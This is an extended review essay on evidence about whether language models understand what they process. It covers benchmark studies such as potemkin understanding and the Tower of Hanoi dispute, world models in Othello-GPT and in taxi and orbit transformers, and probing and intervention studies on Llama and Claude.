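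More recent physics tests use different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with PhysiCo's. *TriPhysBench* (2026) uses videos of physical events, and the best of its six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 0.50 out of 1 for correct answers. *PhysMent* (2026) lets models experiment in a physics simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67% with up to 20 rounds of experiments, and GPT-5.5 scored 51% with up to five. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on easy scenes involving a single concept, but most models scored below 40% on hard ones. *PhysMent* attributes the low scores on hard scenes to imprecise use of the simulator over many steps, not to the difficulty of the concepts. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 have since come out, so these scores are a little dated.

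### Definitions that models can't apply

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) also study the gap between defining a concept and using it, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first argue that we can trust exams, which contain only a few of the possible questions about a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly, so one question about the definition reveals the mistake.

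"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant string as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of strings such that any human interpretation that labels all of them correctly also labels every other relevant string correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it labels a keystone correctly but mislabels other strings. Unless models misunderstand a subject in the same ways people do, they can pass an exam designed for people and still not understand the subject.

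Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often language models can define a concept but fail to apply it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. Guessing, which would get half the answers wrong, would score 1 on this scale, so 0.55 means that just over a quarter of the answers were wrong.

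In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't. To measure such contradictions, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as consistent as o3-mini but still failed about half of the editing tasks, so inconsistency can't fully explain the failures.

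The study's main weakness is that it has no measured human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make, and their rhyme example is convincing. But plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and fail to notice it in someone's story about a bad relationship. The formal definition is also strict. A single wrong answer anywhere means that *f* is not *f*\*, so a person who made one careless mistake about haiku would not count as understanding haiku.

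Another objection is that a definition alone was never good evidence of understanding, even for people. The researchers anticipated this and ran an analysis that credited a model with a concept only if it also answered several classification questions correctly. With this stricter requirement, the models' later answers were only modestly better. The researchers' warning about exams therefore stands, although the newest models in the study date from early 2025 and the rates may be very different now.

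### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that they could make harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involve swapping checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

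Researchers at Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which all write out their working, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They analyzed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had a simulator check every move. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon failed completely. As the puzzles became too hard, the models also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Even when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, they failed at about the same size.

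Many people took this as proof that the models were only parrots. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment instead. The paper was plainly right about the river puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Models had received zero for failing to solve these impossible versions. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis to fewer pairs, but pointed out that most models already failed with three, which takes only 11 moves.

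Lawsen's other criticism was that a long list of moves may not fit in a model's output. But at about 10 tokens a move, the 64,000 available tokens are enough for 12 disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that models choose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, which a choice to stop early doesn't explain.

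The models made more errors per move on the bigger towers, as the original paper's explanation would predict, so the failures weren't just occasional slips adding up. A constant 2% chance of error on every move would produce a first mistake at about the right point on eight disks, but it would also spoil nearly half of the five-disk solutions, and Claude got almost all of those right.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models can produce the general method, which is a fair objection to the claim that they have no access to it. It is weaker evidence that they worked the method out, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the training data surely contain many such programs.

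A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro supports each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had the model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable river puzzles, though, Gemini reliably handled as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, so long answers were no obstacle when the pattern was simple. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

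Later researchers have designed their tests to avoid these objections. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses towers of eight disks or fewer so that output limits don't affect the results. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy in the prompt and studies only how accurately they carry it out. That seems the right use for these puzzles, because few people could write out the 255 moves needed for eight disks without a mistake, even if they understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people.

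### What brittleness means

A system is brittle if a change that shouldn't matter makes it fail. In *ABench-Physics* (2025), all 15 models did worse on "dynamic" physics problems, which vary the conditions, than on fixed ones. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 75% to 48%. Sceptics argue that someone who understood the physics would not lose 20 points or more when the conditions changed, so the models must depend on features of familiar problems.

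People are brittle too, which is a problem for this argument. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, but the premises don't establish it, since the same reasoning would make cows flowers. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that an argument's subject matter changes how well people judge its logic. The Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, is another example. Most do badly when the rule links letters to numbers, and much better when it says that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, although the logic is the same.

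Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave reasoning tasks to language models and people in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). Models and people both handled simple inferences between sentences fairly reliably, and content affected their answers modestly. Both were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, and both did better on the Wason task when it had a realistic setting. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later studies that found the same bias in other kinds of logical inference.

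People and models both sometimes accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. If this doesn't show that people have no grasp of logic, it doesn't show that about models either. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every failure on a variant as proof of parroting, but it doesn't excuse every kind of failure. A model that makes this mistake is responding to the content of the sentences, even if it responds wrongly, and a model that decodes likely messages better than unlikely ones may be doing something similar. But people who can define a rhyme don't usually offer a word that fails to rhyme, so we have no human equivalent for that failure. The comparison also doesn't show that models and people make the same mistakes for the same reason. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the bias from it.

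To decide between these interpretations, researchers need to give people and models the same variants and compare their errors item by item. Lampinen and colleagues did this, but the potemkin study did not. Brittleness also has explanations other than surface statistics. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, for instance, attributes it to a lack of grounding and common sense, but maintains that the models do reason.

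A test can also be unfair because competent speakers would fail it. Some linguists have argued that ChatGPT lacks the principles of grammar because it couldn't draw a correct tree diagram of a difficult sentence. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, answers that his five-year-old uses language very well and can't draw one either. He also describes an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 wrote grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Readers rated the two sets as about equally meaningless and were no better at identifying the author of one set than of the other. In his preliminary tests, models without post-training struggled to write such sentences, and the ability seemed to appear after a small amount of further training that included no grammar questions.

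### What test results show on each account of understanding

On an ability-based account, these experiments test understanding itself, but they measure different abilities. Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether a model can ever follow a rule that no text has used, so a few exact answers are enough. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether a model applies a concept reliably, so a high rate of failure counts against it. Both groups tested GPT-4o, and their results are compatible. The model can choose unrelated verbs on request, against the habits of English, and it can also fail to complete a rhyme it has just explained. Whether it understands rhyme then depends on how reliable it has to be, and we don't require perfection from people.

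Lupyan holds that use is what matters, and on that view models that can converse competently have learned language. More conversations won't persuade people who think understanding also requires something else.

On a model-based account, behaviour is only indirect evidence, and successes are more informative than failures. It is hard to see how a model could translate a sentence into digits, preserving its tense and family relationships, without some internal state that represents them. But we can't tell from the answer what that state is like, or whether the model uses it for anything else. A failure could come from a missing representation, a misread grid, a misunderstood instruction or a slip in a long list of moves. Researchers have to rule out the alternatives one by one, as Yu and colleagues began to do, or look at the activations.

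If understanding also requires the right history or experience, even a perfect PhysiCo score would not show that a model understands, and behavioural evidence could not refute the no-meaning claim.

The exact translations into digits refute the copying claim. The surface-statistics claim also fails if it is meant to cover everything that post-trained models do. It remains plausible for some of what they do, but we can't tell which parts from a model's score on a particular test.

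## World models in small transformers

Test scores can't show which of a model's answers depend on an internal model of the subject, so some researchers look for one in the activations. This is hard to do with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that a novel or a news report describes. It is much easier with a board game, because a short program can work out from a list of moves which pieces stand where. Researchers then know exactly what to look for inside a network that has seen only the moves. For the same reason, they have also trained small transformers on taxi routes, planetary orbits and computer programs.

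### What counts as a world model

A world model has to preserve the structure of some domain and also affect what the system does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this idea into conditions that experiments can test. Their example is a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner by converting camera images of the living room into motor instructions. The network uses a world model if a simple function can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's activations, and that position is enough to determine the instructions.

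The function has to be simple because a powerful enough classifier could itself calculate a chess position from the activations of any network that merely passed the list of moves along. The network must also have learned the representation. If the same simple function could find the floor plan in the raw camera picture, finding it in the activations would not show that the network had learned it. Similarly, plain counts of which words occur together already contain rough information about gender and about which city is the capital of which country, so a language model whose activations contain these facts may not have had to derive them.

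A representation therefore has to carry information that the system uses. A probe can show only that the information is there. A tree's rings record past droughts, but this year's growth doesn't depend on that record. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations.

### Reading the board off Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves does not include the colours.

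In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. They built on work by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues, who had trained language models on chess moves. Those models predicted legal moves accurately and seemed to track the board, but Toshniwal's group did not study their internal representations.

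Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the four central squares are full from the start). Each token began as a random list of numbers, so at first nothing in the network indicated that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues gave it no rules or pictures of the board. They trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000.

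They then tested both versions on new games. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check for memorization, they trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time. Different openings can lead to the same board, so this copy may have seen some of the test positions before, but not the sequences of moves that led to them. This is strong evidence against the copying claim for this network.

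Probes then predicted from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error rate of the same probe on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe with two layers was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This difference shows that the two-layer probe was not calculating the board by itself.

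Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because it classified discs as black or white. They instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These were right 99.6% of the time, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75%. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one calculation for every turn. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong categories.

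The result holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Flipping one square

To see what an intervention should do, consider a game in which Black opens at C5. Letters name the rows and numbers the columns. The move traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black, which leaves this position in the middle of the board (● is black and ○ is white):

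| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | ● | |
| **D** | | ● | ● | |
| **E** | | ○ | ● | |
| **F** | | | | |

White moves next and has three legal moves. C4 traps the disc on D4, C6 traps the one on D5, and E6 traps the one on E5.

Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that they represent D5 as white. On the altered board C6 is illegal, because no black disc lies between it and E4. The change also makes three moves legal: B5 (trapping C5), D3 (trapping D4) and F5 (trapping E5). C4 and E6 stay legal. The input moves haven't changed, so a network that relied only on which moves tend to follow C5 would still favour C6. A network that calculates legal moves from its represented board should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5.

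Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations in 1,000 positions. For each, they ran the model on an unfinished game up to the fourth layer and calculated how the activations for the latest move would have to change for the probe to report the altered board. They made that change, ran the next layer and repeated the process up to the last layer. A single edit wouldn't have been enough, because later layers also draw on earlier activations that still represent the original board.

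They counted each illegal move the network predicted and each legal move it missed as an error, judging legality by the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are the more convincing test because no training game contained one, so statistics about past games could not have supplied the right moves.

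Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition. Their edit is

*x*′ = *x* + *αp*,

where *x* is the list of activations at a layer, *p* is the direction that their probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and *α* sets the strength of the push. Adding this at each layer cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

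Othello-GPT therefore meets both conditions, since its activations encode the state of the board and its predictions depend on that encoding. If the surface-statistics claim means that a network has no internal model of what its input describes, the claim is false for Othello-GPT.

### A board built from many small rules

The interventions don't reveal how the network works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research training programme, examines this question and describes many local rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player has moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank. It shifts the represented state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

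The network seems to work out the legal moves from the board in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. Single neurons in three of the middle layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost without error. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is a useful shortcut because nobody can reach the top left corner within the first five moves. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned only a collection of independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

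This is compatible with the world-model result, although it is sometimes taken as a refutation. The rules explain how the network calculates the board, and the interventions show that it then uses the board. A reader who commented on the report also questioned the contrast between rules and an algorithm. An electronic circuit that adds numbers consists of simple local operations, and an ordinary program for checking Othello moves would look like a mass of unrelated checks if a computer ran them all at once. Othello-GPT has to work in something like this way because the obvious method updates the board after every move, which can take 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers.

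Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough to predict legal moves. But editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, and one of them may be close to what the surface-statistics claim describes.

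### The taxi model's impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They use a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that gives every column a probability of one in seven keeps no record of the game. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, columns are rarely full, so the program's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

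Their better test uses a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. In a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, two states are different only if some sequence of steps is possible from one and not from the other. This leads to two measures:

- **Compression:** If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
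- **Distinction:** If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other, and these should be the continuations that really do differ.

The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step in it a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. Here, two sequences lead to the same state if they bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination.

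| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of real differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models perform very well on the usual tests. The one trained on the shortest routes also found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, but it treated two ways of reaching the same place as equivalent only 10% of the time.

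The researchers drew the street map implied by the random-route model's routes. They kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever a route allowed it, and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have to pass above the streets between them. The researchers then inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random slips.

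In the more practical detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with other random legal ones and checked whether it still reached the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%.

The models trained on shortest routes clearly fail these tests, although the 1% threshold may exaggerate their failure. Such a model should give a legal but pointless turn a low probability, and the test counts that as ruling the turn out. This can't explain the failure of the model trained on random routes, yet that was the model that handled detours well. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns. So a model can imply an absurd map and still produce valid routes after detours, at least on journeys like those in its test set.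 On randomly chosen pairs of intersections, about a fifth of the random-route model's routes were invalid.

On the same measures, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% for compression and 100% for finding real differences between boards. The version trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%. With a 10% chance of an unexpected move, it finished only 5% of games legally. The probes had made the two versions look much more alike. A network can evidently learn a coherent model of the board from moves alone, but whether it does depends on the games it is trained on.

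### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to problems other than orbits:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has got as far as Newton. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new ones accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

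They then tested its "inductive bias", meaning how it generalizes from a few examples. If the transformer had learned Newton's laws, further training on a few forces should be enough for it to work out the rest, because the laws exclude most of the possible answers. They trained it on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers also trained the transformer on forces from about 9,000 systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. From five samples of the predictions, the program produced five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a control, they gave a simple method the same examples along with the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law every time. The examples therefore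 contained enough information, but what the transformer had learned about orbits was not organized in a way that let it use them.

Vafa and colleagues assigned each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained transformers on 100 labelled positions and examined the labels they gave to other positions. A transformer that generalized by board would give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. The transformer already trained on Othello tended instead to group boards that have the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained another type of network further to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

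This finding is compatible with the evidence from Othello-GPT. The interventions show that the network uses the board in the task it learned, while the inductive bias test shows that it doesn't automatically rely on the board in a new task. However, the same study found that learning to predict moves helped the network answer other questions about the board. After further training, the Othello transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that started from scratch.

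*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) challenges the orbit result, arguing that adapting a model to test it corrupts the physics it has learned. If this is right, a model can fail after further training even though it had the relevant structure beforehand.

The other challenge concerns the transformer's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. Like the squares in Othello, the bins began as random lists of numbers, so two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model's representations only roughly reflected which bins were neighbours, and the points of a circular orbit became four blurry clouds. A network that can't represent the distance between two bodies accurately is unlikely to learn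 a law that depends on it.

In experiments with a simple wave, Liu and colleagues measured how well a network recovered the order of the bins. Its error was roughly proportional to *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of training data. With twice as many bins, the network therefore needs a little more than twice as much data to do equally well. They found it easier to drop the bins, give the network the coordinates as plain numbers and add noise to the training data so that small errors didn't accumulate.

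With these changes, a transformer that could look back over a long stretch of an orbit learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When limited to the most recent positions, it learned representations of force. The limit helps because it prevents the model from fitting a curve to the whole orbit but leaves enough information to predict the next position. Under Newton's laws, over a short enough interval, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and the one before.

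Transformers can learn something like Newton's law, which counts against the idea that prediction can only produce curve-fitting. But Liu's group chose a restriction that suits the law they were hoping to find, and someone studying an unknown domain wouldn't know which restriction to choose. The result also shows that a finding of "no world model" depends heavily on which model researchers are looking for. Elliptical orbits are a real regularity, and a network that represents them has captured part of the domain's structure, though not the part it would need to predict a force.

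### Programs and chess

Computer programs also have a hidden state: the values their variables hold at each step. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on code could not learn what the code does. In 2023 Charles Jin and Martin Rinard used probes to look for program states in language models trained on programs, and they described the result in their title as "evidence of meaning". "Meaning" here is what a program does when it runs. If a network's activations contain the state of a program it has only read, the network has gone beyond the code's form in the sense of the Java example. Researchers would still need interventions to show that the network relies on that state when it writes the next line.

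Adam Karvonen (2024) built on Toshniwal's work by looking for representations of the board inside language models trained on lists of chess moves. Chess is a harder case than Othello because its six kinds of piece move in different ways.

A world model in the sense used so far describes only the present state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out the ability to simulate what would happen after an action, which planning requires. A driver can know where she is without having worked out where the next five turns would take her. Good results don't settle whether a system plans, since one of the taxi models nearly always found the shortest route without a coherent map to plan with.

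The best evidence of planning comes not from a language model but from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that uses a transformer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela's activations represent the best moves for later turns, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. Leela receives the board directly, while Othello-GPT has to reconstruct it from the moves. The study shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but not that predicting text teaches it to do so.

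### From closed worlds to ordinary text

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet it represents the board internally, and editing that representation changes the moves it predicts. So "it only predicts the next word" doesn't show that a model has learned only surface statistics, and anyone who makes that claim about a particular model needs evidence about that model.

The Othello results don't show that models trained on ordinary text have world models of what the text describes. Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines the board completely, every game follows the same rules, and random play reaches positions that no sensible player would. Ordinary text leaves out most of what its writers know, and it contains mistakes, lies and fiction.

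People write for a purpose, so text also has more in common with the championship games and the shortest taxi routes than with the random games and routes. The purposeful data produced the less coherent models in both studies, but there was also less of it, so it is hard to tell whether the purpose or the amount of data was responsible. The amount can't fully explain the taxi results, though, because the model trained on shortest routes with traffic had about ten times as many examples as the one trained without traffic, and its scores were hardly better.

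Size could matter in either direction. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters for one simple game, which is plenty to store thousands of separate rules. A large language model has to fit many subjects into its parameters, which may favour compact representations that serve several purposes. But it will have been trained on far fewer examples of most of those subjects than Othello-GPT was of Othello.

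In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on real text, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the neuron contains a very small model of the writer's state of mind. Later work has questioned how much the network's predictions depend on that neuron, which a probe can't test.

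Even a perfect world model of this kind would not refute the no-meaning claim. Othello-GPT's board has the structure of a real one, but nothing connects it to a physical board. A list of moves can't even show whether the letters name rows or columns. If you swap the rows and columns of an Othello board, the starting position and the rules stay the same, so every legal game remains legal. A person could supply that fact in one sentence, which would settle the rest of the layout.

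## What large language models represent internally

Researchers studying full-size language models have no equivalent of the Othello board to check the activations against, so they either choose facts they can look up, such as a city's location, or search the activations for anything recognizable and then test what it does. As with the small models, a finding is much stronger if an intervention supports it.

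### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of geographic location in Meta's Llama 2 models before any post-training. They fed the models names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Fenway Park", saved the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. They did the same for dates, using when historical figures died, when songs, films and books were released, and when New York Times headlines were published.

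The table gives results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. The first column of figures is the share of the variation in true positions or dates that the probe explained, for names it was not trained on. The error is the share of other names that the probe placed closer to the correct spot than the name being tested, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Names | Variation accounted for | Error | Error with the region or period left out of the probe's training |
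|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. A model might have one signal for being in Japan and another for being in Chile, with no information about where either country is. A probe could then learn each country's position from its training examples and produce a map that the model doesn't have. To test this, they trained more probes with every place in one country left out, then used them to locate that country. The error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not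 in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because the model might still have signals for regions that don't follow national borders.

Their interventions were much smaller than their probing study. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single neuron that tracked release dates. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting another neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase such as "one of the oldest cities in". These tests show that the model uses some neurons related to time and place, but they don't show that it uses the map as a whole.

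*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an intervention on a model's internal map of places. If the input mentioned Tokyo, researchers pushed the activations away from the values that a probe associated with Tokyo's coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the country. Worse performance is weaker evidence than a change to a specific, predicted answer, because the push could disrupt many things at once. A better test would shift the activations toward the values for Paris's coordinates and check whether the model answered "France".

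Another objection is that word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models, also contain these maps. An embedding is a fixed list of numbers for each word, learned from which words occur near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran several published probing studies with word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. The embeddings passed the controls that the original studies had used to rule out a purely verbal explanation. Language models sometimes do better, but part of their advantage may come from sorting places into the right countries, which doesn't require arranging them correctly within each country, as a map must.

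*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains where such shapes come from. Suppose that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so December is as close to January as January is to February. In a 12-by-12 table of these counts, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Apart from the overall average, the strongest patterns in such a table are waves that repeat around the year, if the counts fall smoothly with distance. The slowest wave has a cosine and a sine version, whose values for month *m* are

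cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12).

A word embedding compresses a table of how often words appear together by keeping the table's strongest patterns. For the months, those patterns are the coordinates of twelve points on a circle, so the embedding arranges the months in a circle. By similar reasoning, historical dates form a curved line and places form a curved sheet. This has been proved for word embeddings, and the same shapes appear in large language models.

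People mention nearby places together because the places are near each other, so word statistics already contain a map. This is a good reason not to treat the maps found inside language models as evidence of anything beyond word statistics. It also weakens the surface-statistics claim, which assumes that a system relying on how words occur together has no internal model of what the text describes. Whether a model uses its map is a separate question, and there is little evidence that it does.

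The evidence is somewhat better for objects described in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) read the positions of objects off the activations and concluded from interventions that the models used this information. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. Its probes accounted for at most 40% of the variation in spatial facts. Changing activations in the middle layers shifted the answers as predicted, but the representations faded quickly and had little in common across different kinds of spatial task.

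### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model, completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have stored a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

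A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Claude, using 30 million units called features. Many features respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could then trace which features raised the activity of which others. These traces describe the imitation, so they are only a hypothesis about Claude itself.

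Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that "Dallas" switches on features for Texas, that "capital" switches on features that favour naming a capital city, and that the two groups together switch on features that favour the word "Austin". They also found a shortcut that leads to the answer without the intermediate step, so the model was using an association and a two-step inference at the same time.

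They tested the hypothesis on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the capital-naming features, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-naming features made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most important test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the state that the model was representing internally. They first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A model that had only linked the words "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" should have kept answering "Austin", because the prompt still said Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, but some needed a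 stronger intervention.

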